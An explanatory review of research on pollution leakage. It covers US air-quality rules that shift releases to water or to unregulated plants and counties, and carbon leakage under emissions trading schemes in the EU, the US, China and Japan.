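Water releases roughly doubled, but from a low starting level. In the 2016 draft, the average plant in nonattainment counties released about 1,700 pounds of particulate chemicals a year to the air and 338 pounds to water. A 38 per cent cut in air releases is therefore about 646 pounds, and a 105 per cent rise in water releases is about 355 pounds. That would be a leakage rate of 55 per cent by weight.

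But the plants that Gibson counts as regulated released more to the air than average, about 8,970 pounds a year before regulation. If their water releases were no higher than other plants', the same percentages give a leakage rate of only 10 per cent. Because the method averages percentage changes, a plant that goes from 2 pounds to 4 counts as much as one that goes from 20,000 to 40,000. If small dischargers had the largest percentage increases, even 10 per cent could be too high.

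The increase also comes entirely from plants that were already discharging to water, since Gibson reports that no plant started releasing to a new medium after regulation. The data contain only about a quarter as many annual reports of water releases as of air releases, so most plants don't seem to have discharged to water.

When Gibson also weighted each chemical by its toxicity, the estimated increase in water releases became larger but so imprecise that it could be zero. The evidence was clearer that plants had shifted some of their most toxic waste into waste piles, leaks and spills, which the inventory groups together. Gibson left these weights out of the main analysis, partly because the weight for a single chemical can vary a thousandfold depending on the method.

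### Coal plants and Chinese factories

One would most expect to find a shift at coal-fired power stations because of their scrubbers. Bi (2017) tested for one using TRI reports from 228 coal plants. After controlling for production scale and for air inspections and enforcement, Bi found that nonattainment status significantly increased toxic releases to both water and land.

Bi found this using whole counties, where Greenstone and Gamper-Rabindran had found nothing. Tall chimneys may explain the difference. Gibson notes that a plant with a tall chimney affects distant monitors more than nearby ones, so regulators may well pursue a coal plant wherever it stands in the county. If so, Bi's broader definition suits power stations much better than Gibson's one-kilometre rule.

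In the most direct recent test, *From air to water*, Xiang, Fan and Yu (2026) studied a 2001 Chinese policy that imposed stricter air-quality requirements on a list of key cities. Regulated firms cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by 15.9 per cent, but their discharges of chemical oxygen demand rose by 11.0 per cent. Chemical oxygen demand measures how much oxygen it takes to break down the pollutants in water. It can't be compared with tonnes of sulphur dioxide, so these figures don't give a leakage rate.

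The study covers heavily polluting manufacturers from 1998 to 2005. Xiang and colleagues also report that the ratio of water to air pollution rose by 11.4 per cent, but an 11 per cent rise in water pollution and a 16 per cent fall in air pollution should raise it by about 32 per cent. They may have calculated the ratio for a different set of firms or defined it differently.

Most of the shift to water pollution in this study came from firms that added equipment, such as wet scrubbers, at the end of the process. Firms that changed the production process itself cut sulphur dioxide without adding to water pollution, which fits the materials balance argument. EPA's analysis of 470,000 American projects to reduce waste at its source is consistent with this result. Reported releases fell sharply in the year of the project and kept falling for at least five years. EPA's estimate of the releases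 these projects prevented from 1991 to 2021 is uncertain, ranging from 6 to 19 billion pounds.

Pollution can also move to water when no equipment captures it. *When the fire ends* examines China's ban on burning straw in the fields. The ban reduced fires and air pollution, but farmers had burned straw partly to kill pests and fertilise the soil. They turned to pesticides and chemical fertilisers instead, and water pollution rose. Unlike the factory studies, this study estimates the effects of both changes, and it concludes that damage to health from dirtier water offset much of the gain from cleaner air.

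### Federal limits on scrubber wastewater and coal ash

In 2015, EPA issued two rules that limited where a coal plant could put the waste from cleaning its smoke. One set the wastewater limits already described, and the other set technical requirements for the landfills and ponds that hold coal ash, which had been exempt from many provisions of the federal waste law. Gibson expected both rules to constrain firms. Gibson's data end in 2014, so they show how plants behaved before either rule existed.

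The wastewater rule has changed repeatedly since then. EPA postponed some of the rule's deadlines in 2017, and a federal appeals court upheld the delay in 2019, according to Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme. EPA revised the limits in 2020, setting less strict standards for units that would stop burning coal by the end of 2028, according to the programme's *Regulatory Tracker*.

EPA's *Supplemental Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2024) revised the requirements again, covering wastewater from scrubbers, water that carries ash away from the bottom of the boiler, and liquid that seeps out of stored coal waste.

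EPA postponed the 2024 rule's zero-discharge deadline to the end of 2034 and gave existing plants until the end of 2031 to assess how they might comply (EPA, 2025). Its fact sheet cites growing demand and supply-chain risks for treatment equipment. The extension took effect on 2 March 2026, according to *EPA Finalizes Steam ELG Deadline Extension Rule*, a summary by APPA, a trade association for public utilities. The summary also describes temporary relief from enforcement while regulators update plants' permits. In January 2026, EPA corrected typographical errors in some of the new deadlines.

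Under these dates, a coal plant has eight years from the end of 2026 to stop discharging scrubber wastewater altogether, although its permit may limit what the water contains in the meantime. The rule also applies only to power plants. The steelworks and other metal plants where Gibson found the largest increase in water releases come under other rules. The federal list of priority water pollutants has 126 entries, while Gibson's data cover 689 chemicals.

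## Census and plant records on pollution moved to unregulated counties

Gibson estimates that regulating a plant raised air releases at the firm's other plants by 11 per cent, which suggests that firms move work to places with weaker rules. But the register Gibson used has no good measure of output, and it began in 1987, about fifteen years after the county rules.

### Jobs and sales after 1970

Curtis and colleagues avoid both problems by using confidential records from the US Census Bureau, which surveyed every American manufacturing plant in 1963, in 1967 and every five years after that. The records list each plant's owner, workforce and sales, and show when it closed. The main analysis follows plants that were already open in 1963 in industries that emit a lot of dust and soot, such as paper, cement, and iron and steel.

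Congress strengthened the Act in 1970, but EPA published no list of nonattainment counties until 1978, so Curtis and colleagues rebuilt the list from old monitor readings. They found 274 counties over the limit for total suspended particulates (airborne particles of nearly all sizes) and counted them as regulated until 1987, even if their air improved. They then ran an event study, a difference-in-differences comparison with a separate estimate for each year. Plants in the two groups of counties followed similar paths before the law. Afterwards the gap widened for fifteen years, and by 1987 employment was 26 per cent lower and sales 30 per cent lower at regulated plants, relative to unregulated ones. Closed plants count as zeros in these figures.

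Closures were concentrated in firms that could shift production to another plant. Among firms with several plants, a regulated plant was 15 percentage points more likely than an unregulated one to have left the industry by 1987. Regulation made no difference to closures at firms with a single plant.

Curtis and colleagues also studied the unregulated plants of firms that had plants in both kinds of county before the law. For each extra tenth of a firm's workforce in counties that became regulated, employment at its unregulated plants was about 4 per cent higher in 1982 and sales were about 7 per cent higher. Spending on fuel grew too, so some pollution probably moved with the jobs. Unregulated counties close to regulated ones also gained jobs, though not many. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure to nearby regulation gained 2.4 per cent more employment than one at the 25th.

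The regulated counties included many old industrial cities, which may have been losing factories anyway. Employment in cleaner industries fell by about 10 per cent in the same counties. Curtis and colleagues think the rules hurt those industries too. But if an unrelated decline caused the whole 10 per cent drop, the loss specific to polluting industries would be about 17 per cent rather than 25.

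There is also some doubt about which counties the law covered. In the early 1970s EPA formally designated large regions, and more than two-thirds of counties were in a region that failed the air quality standards. Estimates based on those regions are smaller and less precise. Curtis and colleagues argue that regulators concentrated on the most polluted counties within each region, and those counties did lose jobs relative to their neighbours in the same region.

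### Separating lost jobs from moved jobs

Some of that 26 per cent gap reflects growth at unregulated plants. To estimate how much, Curtis and colleagues built a model of 722 local labour markets in which firms choose where to produce. The model fits the data best with a productivity loss of 3.5 per cent in regulated areas. With that loss, sales fall by 8.7 per cent at regulated plants and rise by 5.1 per cent at unregulated ones, so about 60 per cent of the gap is contraction and about 40 per cent is leakage. Employment moves in step with sales in the model.

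If the same split holds for the gap in 1987, regulated plants had about 17 per cent fewer workers than they would have had without the rule, and unregulated plants had about 13 per cent more. Treating the full 26 per cent gap as the effect on regulated plants would overstate that effect by about half.

The split depends on the model's structure, and some of the estimates used to fit it are provisional. Still, the direction of the error is hard to dispute. Schmitz (2024) built a similar model for fine-particle rules and also found that ignoring spillovers exaggerates job losses in polluting industries, although it understates job losses in clean industries.

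Removing the most obviously affected plants from the comparison group only partly solves the problem. Curtis and colleagues already left out unregulated plants whose owners had a regulated plant in the same industry. In the model, sales at the unregulated plants of regulated firms grow by 21.6 per cent, including sales from newly opened plants. Sales at other firms in the same areas also grow, by 5.8 per cent, and those firms stay in the comparison group.

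### Emissions at a firm's other plants

Employment is only a rough guide to pollution. In *Intrafirm Leakage* (2020), Samy Soliman used the Toxics Release Inventory from 1992 to 2014 to study emissions of volatile organic compounds, which react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight to form ozone. Much of the evidence comes from 2004, when a stricter ozone standard put 207 more counties into nonattainment.

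The inventory often lists subsidiaries as separate companies, which would hide any shift between plants with the same ultimate owner. Samy Soliman linked company names that produced similar search engine results, then kept the plants of companies listed on the stock market. Regulated plants cut their emissions by 19 to 24 per cent, while plants that the ozone rules never covered, in the same firm and industry, raised theirs by 28 to 30 per cent.

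The average firm with both kinds of plant had 1.4 regulated plants and 1.6 unregulated ones, with similar emissions at each. Samy Soliman's rough calculation implies that such a firm cut emissions by about 47,000 pounds a year at its regulated plants and raised them by about 82,000 at its unregulated ones, a leakage rate of about 175 per cent. Adding up each firm's reported emissions gives a lower rate of around 100 per cent, because the average firm's total did not fall. Firms with two or more regulated plants increased their total emissions.

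The rise at unregulated plants is clear only when Samy Soliman compares plants within the same county and year. Without that control, the rise is about a sixth as large and statistically insignificant. There is a good case for the control because Chinese imports, shale gas and other local rules affected counties very differently. But the firm totals can't include it, and they also show no clear rise at the average firm's unregulated plants. The "fully offset" finding is therefore less certain than the plant-level estimates suggest.

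The pattern across industries makes the shift more believable. Concrete is expensive to transport, so a distant plant can't easily replace a local one, and Samy Soliman found no leakage in such industries. He did find leakage in industries whose products are easier to transport, such as synthetic rubber, although the difference between the two groups was not always statistically significant. A firm's plants in unrelated industries did not increase their emissions. False reporting is unlikely to explain the shift, because a company that wants to please regulators has no reason to exaggerate its emissions elsewhere.

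Uneven enforcement can have a similar effect to uneven rules. Since 1999, EPA has told inspection agencies to label certain breaches of the Clean Air Act "high priority" and resolve them on a timetable. In *High Priority Violations and Intra-firm Pollution Substitution*, Rijal and Khanna (2017) studied compliant plants whose owners had a high-priority violation at another plant. They compared each with a similar plant in the same state, industry and year whose owner had no current violation in that industry. The compliant plants emitted about 35 per cent more toxic air pollution than their matches, a difference of roughly 1,700 pounds a year. The difference was 44 per cent at plants that had never had a high-priority violation, and was not statistically significant at plants that had.

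The size of this effect depends heavily on how the plants are matched. When Rijal and Khanna required both plants to be in the same county, the estimate was 104 per cent, based on about a third of the cases. Firms with a violating plant also had more compliant plants, about seven on average compared with three, and the matching did not correct for that. The figures are provisional because they come from a conference draft three years older than the journal article, Rijal and Khanna (2020).

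### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Years | Measure | Regulated plants | Unregulated or compliant plants of the same firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtis and colleagues | 1963–1987 | Employment | −26% relative to unregulated plants | +4% per extra tenth of the firm's workforce in regulated counties |
| Samy Soliman | 1992–2014 | Volatile organic compounds | −19 to −24% | +28 to +30% |
| Rijal and Khanna | 2000–2014 | Toxic air emissions | Not estimated | +35% |

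Samy Soliman also co-wrote the census study, and the two papers' findings are compatible because jobs and emissions can move separately. A firm might move only its dirtiest process, such as a coating line, which would shift most of its solvent fumes but few of its jobs. If it installs a filter instead, emissions fall without any jobs moving. The 26 per cent fall in employment therefore doesn't measure how much pollution left the regulated counties.

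The rules also came decades apart and covered different pollutants. In the early 1970s many plants had little control equipment, so they could probably make large cuts in dust and soot without moving anything. By 2004 the cheap improvements may have been gone, which would make a transfer to another county more attractive. This is a guess, since neither study tests it. Curtis and colleagues also warn that short studies miss much of the movement, because restrictions on expanding a regulated plant take years to have their full effect.

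Samy Soliman's estimates apply to listed companies. Privately owned plants did not respond to the ozone rules, and including them makes the leakage estimate smaller and statistically insignificant. The smaller estimate doesn't mean the rules worked better, since the private plants made no cuts in response to them either.

The studies also define leakage differently. Samy Soliman mostly counts pollution that stays inside a firm, while the census model includes customers who switch to a rival. Samy Soliman did look for growth at rivals and found little. Having ten more regulated plants within 200 kilometres was associated with a rise of about 0.9 per cent in an unregulated plant's emissions. But this test would miss customers who switched to a rival farther away.

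### Power stations near the downwind border

Pollution can leave a county even when the plant stays. Morehouse and Rubin (*Downwind and Out*, 2026) calculated that half of the emissions from American coal plants leave the state within six hours and 99 per cent leave the county. A county's own monitors therefore miss most of the pollution. Owners and local officials can make it leave sooner by putting the plant near the border that is usually downwind.

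Many coal plants do stand near borders, but that proves little. They need water, and rivers and lakes form a large share of county and state borders. Morehouse and Rubin therefore tested whether plants were on the side of the county that the wind would favour. For each plant they drew one triangle downwind and another upwind, and measured how much of each fell inside the home county. If nobody considered the wind, the downwind area would be the smaller one about half the time. They used natural-gas plants as a comparison, because these also need sites with water and power lines but pollute much less. Morehouse and Rubin (2021), the working-paper version, gives these results:

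| Smaller area downwind than upwind | 515 coal plants | 1,258 gas plants | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the home county | 57.7% | 48.7% | 50% |
| In the home state | 54.2% | 45.7% | 50% |
| In both | 35.3% | 24.6% | 25% |

If plants were sited at random, a county result as high as the one for coal would occur about three times in 10,000. The effect is modest, though. A share of 57.7 per cent would result if about 15 per cent of coal plants were sited according to the wind and the rest at random.

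It is less clear that regulation caused this. The pattern was about as strong among plants built before the first Clean Air Act in 1963, when there were no federal air standards to avoid. Local officials may have preferred the smoke to fall on people who couldn't vote in their elections. *Gone with the Wind*, a study by James Monogan and colleagues, found a similar pattern for large industrial polluters near state borders. According to *Air polluters more likely to locate near downwind state borders* (2017), a summary from Indiana University, this pattern was stronger in states with programmes to attract heavy industry, which suggests that state governments played a part. It was also stronger in states with many environmental groups, perhaps because companies wanted to avoid local opposition.

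Whatever the motive, wind carries pollution across county lines, which weakens a rule that judges each county by its own air. Morehouse and Rubin found that several counties that violated federal standards received substantial pollution from coal plants in counties that met them. Stricter permits for factories in the violating counties can't remove that pollution. In 2011, the EPA issued a separate rule that limits power-plant emissions across 27 states based on where the pollution ends up.

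### How a leaky rule can still save lives

When regulated plants emit less, the wind also carries less of their smoke into neighbouring counties, but production that moves there adds some pollution back. Curtis and colleagues found that these two effects roughly cancelled out. Particulate levels fell in regulated counties. In nearby unregulated counties, the estimate was a small increase, but the true change could easily be zero.

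To find the national effect, they combined their production model with one that traces how pollution travels and how many people breathe it. They estimate that the rule reduced deaths from pollution by 1.7 per cent, or about 10,500 a year.

In the model, production moves to unregulated areas. Sales fall by 8.3 per cent in regulated areas and rise by 16.4 per cent in unregulated ones. Regulated areas started with about two-thirds of the industry, so the gain in dollars is as large as the loss. The two match because the model assumes that consumers spend a fixed amount on these goods. Prices rise by about 2 per cent, so people buy about 2 per cent less.

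Most of the benefit must therefore come from cleaner production. Under the model's assumptions, regulated plants emit about half as much per dollar of sales as before. Suppose that regulated areas originally emitted 66 units and unregulated areas 34, in line with their shares of the industry. After the rule, they emit about 30 and 40. Total emissions fall from 100 to 70, and the leakage rate for pollution is only about a sixth, even though the leakage rate for sales is 100 per cent. Subtracting the percentage change in unregulated areas from the change in regulated ones would give a cut of about 70 per cent, but emissions actually fall by about 55 per cent in regulated areas and 30 per cent overall.

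The halving is calculated rather than measured, using a figure from earlier research for how strongly a plant's costs respond to stricter regulation. Curtis and colleagues also tried doubling that figure, so that the same productivity loss implies a smaller cut in emissions. By their cost-benefit formula, the rule would then save about 4,000 lives a year. It would still be worth its cost if society valued a life at $165,000 or more in 1970 dollars, which is up from $70,000 in the main estimate but below the $512,000 benchmark they cite.

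Moving production also made the rule cheaper. When Curtis and colleagues stopped firms in their model from shifting work between their own plants, prices rose by 2.6 per cent instead of 2.0, and the health benefits hardly changed.

The ozone rules may have done some good even if Samy Soliman is right that emissions did not fall, because attainment counties have fewer people on average. Leakage of 100 per cent by weight could therefore be closer to a third when measured by harm. Soliman argues that moving pollution doesn't improve health, because studies find that harm rises in proportion to exposure, but this holds only if as many people breathe the pollution in its new location. The effect on ozone itself is harder to predict, because the amount that forms from a pound of organic compounds depends on what else is in the local air.

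## Carbon leakage in economic models and in observed data

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Moving emissions to another country therefore doesn't reduce the harm, whereas moving soot to a county with fewer people can save lives. This means that a carbon leakage rate measured in tonnes also measures how much of the harm leaks. The unregulated area is also much larger for carbon. In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) count 38 emissions trading systems in operation in 2025, covering about 23 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions.

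### How a carbon price can raise emissions elsewhere

The most familiar channel is what economists call the competitiveness channel, which covers both lost sales and relocated investment. If European steelworks have to pay for their emissions, their steel costs more, and some customers buy from mills in India or Turkey, which then burn more coal. This can happen within months if the foreign mills have spare capacity. A steel company may also build its next furnace outside Europe. This shift is usually slower but harder to undo, because a furnace runs for decades.

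Emissions abroad can also rise without any customer or factory moving. When countries with a carbon price burn less coal, the world price of coal falls and other countries burn more. This is called the energy channel. Suppose the regulated countries burn 10 million tonnes less. For every dollar the price falls, mines produce 3 million tonnes less and the other countries burn 1 million tonnes more. Supply and demand match again once the price has fallen by $2.50. The other countries are then burning an extra 2.5 million tonnes, so the leakage rate is 25 per cent. If the mines produced the same amount at any price, the other countries would burn all 10 million tonnes and the leakage rate would be 100 per cent.

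A carbon price can also reduce emissions in unregulated countries, an effect called negative leakage. The price gives regulated firms a reason to develop cleaner processes, and if those processes are cheap enough, firms in unregulated countries adopt them too.

Income effects are harder to predict. A carbon price changes how much people earn and what their money buys, and so how much they consume. Chen and colleagues cite models in which this effect reduces emissions elsewhere and one in which it increases them.

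Some leakage happens within a country. Most trading systems exempt small plants, and models by Kurz and by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this exemption shifts production to those plants, which often pollute more. If a cap makes electricity more expensive, households and firms may also burn more gas or oil themselves.

### How a model produces a leakage rate

Of the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues compared, 64 per cent used a computable general equilibrium model, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market at once. The modeller starts with a table of what each industry in each region bought and sold in a past year. The modeller gives each industry a formula for how easily it can replace fuel with machinery or labour, gives households one for how they spend their income, and sets these formulas so that the model reproduces the table. The modeller then adds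 a carbon price or a cap in one region, and a computer searches for new prices at which every market balances. The modeller calculates the leakage rate from the change in each region's emissions.

The leakage a model predicts depends heavily on its formulas, as an example with a single market shows. Suppose European buyers use 120 million tonnes of steel a year, 100 million from European mills and 20 million imported, and making each tonne emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A carbon price raises the price of European steel by 5 per cent and leads European mills to cut their emissions to 1.8 tonnes per tonne of steel. How many customers switch to imports depends on the Armington elasticity, which measures how readily buyers replace a domestic product with a foreign version.

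| Armington elasticity | Imports (million tonnes) | Cut in European emissions | Rise in foreign emissions | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.7 | 23.0 | 3.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 23.5 | 26.2 | 6.9 | 26% |

Doubling the elasticity nearly doubles the leakage rate. Modellers usually take the elasticity from past trade data, which may not show how trade would respond to a large and lasting price difference.

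The other important assumption is how strongly fuel supply responds to price, as in the coal example and in Carbone's simulations. Many models remove one channel of leakage altogether by not letting capital move between countries, so firms can't relocate their investment. Most also leave out transport costs, which protect producers of heavy, cheap goods from foreign competition.

### What the modelling studies found

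Across 25 modelling studies, Chen and colleagues found leakage rates from minus 8.25 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27.27 per cent. They warn against applying the mean to any particular scheme. The mean combines results from different industries, countries and policies, and some studies contribute many more estimates than others.

They ran a regression on 217 estimates from these studies to see which features went with high or low leakage rates. When the policy covered an extra 10 per cent of the world's emissions, the leakage rate was nearly 5 percentage points lower, presumably because there were fewer places left for emissions to go. Leakage also depends on which countries join. In one model they cite, by Paroussos and colleagues, leakage through the competitiveness channel fell from 28 to 3 per cent when China joined the EU's effort.

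Policies designed to prevent leakage lowered the leakage rate by about 9 percentage points. Charges on imports lowered it by about 8 points. Subsidies linked to output lowered it by 6.5 points, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

General equilibrium models gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the other models often cover only one exposed industry, such as electricity, and leave out adjustments in the rest of the economy. But two earlier reviews found higher rates in general equilibrium models, so the type of model may matter less than which studies a reviewer includes.

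In the regression, a higher carbon price slightly lowered the leakage rate, although one might expect the opposite. A higher price can displace more emissions and still lower the rate if the cut at home grows by a larger proportion. Chen and colleagues describe the effect as close to zero. But their coefficient appears to be per dollar, in which case a carbon price $50 higher would go with a leakage rate about 10 percentage points lower, as large as the effect of the anti-leakage policies. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they dropped the general equilibrium models, so it's probably best not to rely on it, whatever its size.

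### What researchers have measured

Chen and colleagues also reviewed studies of what happened after governments introduced trading systems. They started with 38 such studies and discarded 15 because of a medium or high risk of bias, for example from a poor comparison group. They then pooled comparable results for each type of leakage:

| What the studies measured | Studies | Pooled effect | 95 per cent interval |
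|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods, by value or carbon content | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity generation outside the capped US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions at regulated firms' subsidiaries in unregulated areas | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Number or value of investments outside the scheme | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

These figures have different units, and none of them is a leakage rate. The trade figure means roughly that trade in the affected goods changed by 3 per cent. The investment figure combines counts of subsidiaries with sums of money. It is clearly above zero, so firms did invest more outside the schemes, but it can't be converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide or used to conclude that investment leakage is 36 times as large as trade leakage.

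A small effect on trade can also mean a fairly large leakage rate. In the steel example, a 3 per cent rise in imports gives a leakage rate of about 6 per cent. A 9 per cent rise, the top of the range in the table, gives about 16 per cent. Three studies with a pooled effect near zero therefore can't rule out the leakage through trade that a typical model predicts.

The average for electricity combines different estimates for different fuels. Coal-fired generation outside the capped states rose slightly, by 0.05, which is just statistically significant. The estimate for other generation, mostly gas, is much larger at 0.39, but the true effect could range from a slight fall to a rise twice that size.

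The investment result has the strongest statistics, but some of the research behind it is more mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a study of German companies by Koch and Basse Mama as evidence that firms moved investment abroad, especially in industries that can relocate easily. In Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*, Koch instead emphasized that most German companies in the EU scheme that operated internationally did not invest more outside the EU because of it. The effect was particularly small in energy-intensive industries, where plants are expensive to move.

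D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, found that firms with energy-intensive technology were more likely to invest outside the EU scheme. They estimated how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a firm invests there, whereas Koch looked for a change in regulated firms' total foreign investment. A firm could move one project without changing its total by much, which might partly explain why the results differ. An earlier version of D'Arcangelo and Galeotti's study found an overall effect that Chen and colleagues describe as small.

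### French manufacturers under the EU scheme

The EU's emissions trading system began in 2005 and covers more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) studied French manufacturers from 1996 to 2012, using official records of their fuel use, finances and imports.

The scheme's rules make it possible to compare similar regulated and unregulated firms, because they apply to plants rather than firms. A plant has to join if its boilers and furnaces have a capacity of at least 20 megawatts. A firm with one 25-megawatt plant and one 5-megawatt plant is therefore regulated, while a firm with two 15-megawatt plants is not, although both have 30 megawatts in total. Colmer and colleagues matched regulated firms with unregulated ones in the same industry that had similar emissions, size, imports and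 fuel mix in 2000, then compared how the two groups changed.

The groups followed similar paths until 2005. From 2005 to 2007, emissions at regulated firms fell by 14 per cent relative to those at matched firms, and from 2008 to 2012 they were about 16 per cent lower. Employment did not detectably fall, and neither did value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it pays for materials. Scaled up, the estimates imply an average reduction of 5.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

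Colmer and colleagues then looked for signs that the emissions had moved. Firms could have imported their most carbon-intensive parts instead of making them, but imports did not clearly rise. They roughly calculate that the largest increase consistent with the data would explain at most a tenth of the improvement in emissions per euro of value added. If customers had switched to unregulated rivals, value added and employment should have fallen at regulated firms. Moving production between a firm's French plants would not distort the result, because the study adds up all of them, including the unregulated ones. The firms also did not buy a larger share of their energy as electricity.

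The regulated firms spent more on cleaner production equipment, such as efficient boilers. In interviews with managers at 140 French manufacturers in 2009, more than 30 per cent reported improvements such as recovering waste heat. So most of the cut in emissions probably came from abatement rather than leakage.

The estimates are imprecise, so a loss could have gone undetected. The cut in emissions from 2008 to 2012 could be anywhere from about 2 per cent to more than 25 per cent. For the first three years, the data are compatible with a loss of about a fifth of value added. A loss of more than about 6 per cent is unlikely for the later period, which therefore provides much better evidence against a large shift of production.

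Even after matching, regulated firms typically emitted about two and a half times as much in 2000 as the firms they were matched with. When Colmer and colleagues required much closer matches, they lost almost half the sample and none of the effects remained statistically significant, although the estimated cut for the first phase was similar. Results also differ between countries. Other researchers found that the scheme reduced manufacturers' emissions in Norway but found no reduction in Germany.

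Data on whole industries suggest much more leakage. In *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023) compared regulated industries in the EU with the same industries in other countries between 2000 and 2016. Emissions fell in the EU industries but rose by a larger amount in the foreign ones, which Böning and colleagues interpret as leakage.

The comparison doesn't provide enough evidence for that conclusion. China built an enormous steel industry in those years, mostly to supply its own construction boom, and would have done so without a European carbon price. The foreign industries in this study are the comparison group, but they are also where leaked emissions would appear. There is no third group to show how fast they would have grown if the EU had done nothing. Colmer and colleagues have better evidence on whether French firms moved their emissions, but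 they can't observe what happened in foreign factories.

### Power stations next to a carbon cap

A regulated area can switch to outside suppliers much more easily for electricity than for steel, because the same wires connect power stations on both sides of the border. Peter Maniloff and Harrison Fell studied the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a cap-and-trade scheme for power stations in several north-eastern US states, during a period when nearby Pennsylvania and Ohio had no cap.

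*Beneficial Leakage*, a conference version of work by Maniloff and Fell (2015), compared how much of their capacity power stations used before and after the cap. Coal plants in the RGGI states used 10 percentage points less of their capacity. Efficient gas plants in the neighbouring states used more, by 12 points in Pennsylvania and 6 in Ohio. Transmission from those two states also increased compared with transmission to other uncapped areas, which supports the idea that they were replacing the lost electricity.

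By Maniloff and Fell's rough calculation, a quarter to a third of the apparent cut in emissions leaked, but total emissions still fell because the replacement power was cleaner. A coal plant emits about 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and an efficient gas plant about 0.4. If neighbouring gas plants replaced all the lost coal power, 100 per cent of the output would leak but only 40 per cent of the emissions. They estimate that the switch to neighbouring gas plants reduced the two areas' combined emissions by an extra 3 to 5 per cent.

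This is hard to measure because the fracking boom made gas cheaper in the same years, which would have displaced some coal anyway. Maniloff and Fell controlled for fuel prices, and the published version of their paper, *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018), keeps the main finding of less coal power inside RGGI and more gas power around it. Zhou and Huang, in another study that Chen and colleagues reviewed, attributed more of the growth in gas power to cheap gas than to the cap.

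Maguire and Munasib are less positive about RGGI. They used the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison from a weighted mix of other states, and found lower emissions from coal power but no fall in total emissions from electricity. They also found some evidence of leakage to neighbouring states.

Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl (2018) found that California's cap-and-trade programme reduced generation at efficient gas plants in the state and increased coal-fired generation elsewhere in the western US. They estimated the leakage rate at about 70 per cent. With the emission figures above, coal plants would have to replace only 28 per cent of the lost gas power to produce that rate. If they had replaced all of it, the rate would have been 250 per cent. A regulator who knew how much electricity crossed the state border, but not which kind of plant generated it, couldn't tell whether the cap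 had reduced or increased total emissions.

### Sister companies in China and Japan

China piloted carbon trading in several regions before starting a national system. In *Carbon Leakage within Firm Ownership Networks*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) used tax records to follow regulated firms and unregulated firms with the same owners. The regulated firms moved production to the unregulated ones, whose emissions rose by 8.3 per cent. Across both groups, the pilots had no statistically significant effect on total emissions. An imprecise estimate could hide a modest fall or rise, so this result doesn't establish a leakage rate of 100 per cent.

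The shift happened mainly where regulators allocated permits by total tonnes, possibly because firms there could sell the permits they no longer needed after moving production. If a factory with permits for 1,000 tonnes moves half its output to a sister company, it keeps all its permits and can sell about 500. If the regulator instead issues permits for each unit produced, the factory loses half its permits along with half its output and has none left over to sell.

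Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama introduced their own trading systems at around the same time, with the opposite result. Toshi Arimura and Taisuke Sadayuki analysed about 15,000 large Japanese facilities from 2009 to 2014. Arimura reports in *Impact of Regional Emission Trading Systems on a Firm's Overall Carbon Footprint* that regulated facilities cut their emissions by an average of 5.7 per cent in Tokyo and 1.6 per cent in Saitama. The same firms' unregulated facilities in other prefectures cut theirs by 2.5 per cent. Arimura attributes this to the firms learning to use energy more efficiently and applying the lessons everywhere.

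This is one of the few measured cases of negative leakage, and the result held across several samples and methods. But the timing is a concern, because Japan had to save electricity after the 2011 earthquake and Fukushima nuclear accident. If firms with facilities around Tokyo tried harder than other firms to do so at all their sites, some of the 2.5 per cent would be unrelated to carbon trading.

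A firm can also outsource work to a supplier, and a study of the firm's own facilities would miss this. *Does Tokyo and Saitama Emission Trading Scheme Induce Technological Innovation* reports no overall increase in outsourcing among regulated firms, but an increase among those that did little research and development. These firms may have had fewer ideas for saving energy and so found it easier to comply by outsourcing.

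The kind of emissions covered might explain part of the difference between the two countries. Tokyo's scheme covers many offices and other commercial buildings. A company can't move the heating of its Tokyo office to another prefecture, but it can much more easily move a factory's orders to a sister plant. The carbon price doesn't seem to explain the difference, since it averaged only about $5 a tonne in the Chinese pilots.

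### Why the models predict more leakage than the data show

Modelled and measured leakage are largely consistent for electricity. Caron and colleagues' model of California's programme, for example, gave a leakage rate of 45 per cent. They differ mostly for manufacturing, where models often predict substantial leakage through trade but researchers have observed little.

Free permits are probably a large part of the reason. Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) reports that free permits have covered more than 90 per cent of the EU's industrial emissions. Until 2012, carbon-intensive industries as a whole received more permits than they needed. Suppose a plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year, a permit costs €20, and the government gives the plant 95,000 permits. The plant pays €100,000 for the other 5,000 permits it needs, instead of €2 million for all of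 them. If closing the plant means losing the free permits, moving abroad saves only €100,000 in permit costs.

In theory the plant still has the full incentive to cut emissions, because every tonne it avoids leaves it with a permit it can sell for €20. Free permits would then prevent relocation without weakening abatement. The cuts at French manufacturers show that firms can respond to the carbon price even when most of their permits are free. Bruegel is more sceptical. Industrial emissions in the EU fell by less than 9 per cent between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30 per cent in the energy sector, which had to buy most of its permits. But power companies could replace coal with gas, wind and solar, while steelmakers had fewer options, so free permits can't explain the whole difference.

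Prices were also low. EU permits were almost worthless by the end of 2007, and after a brief recovery they cost between €8 and €15 for most of the period to 2012. At those prices few firms had much reason to move. Low prices may well have prevented leakage in Europe, where moving production often means leaving the country, though the Chinese pilots show that they don't always do so.

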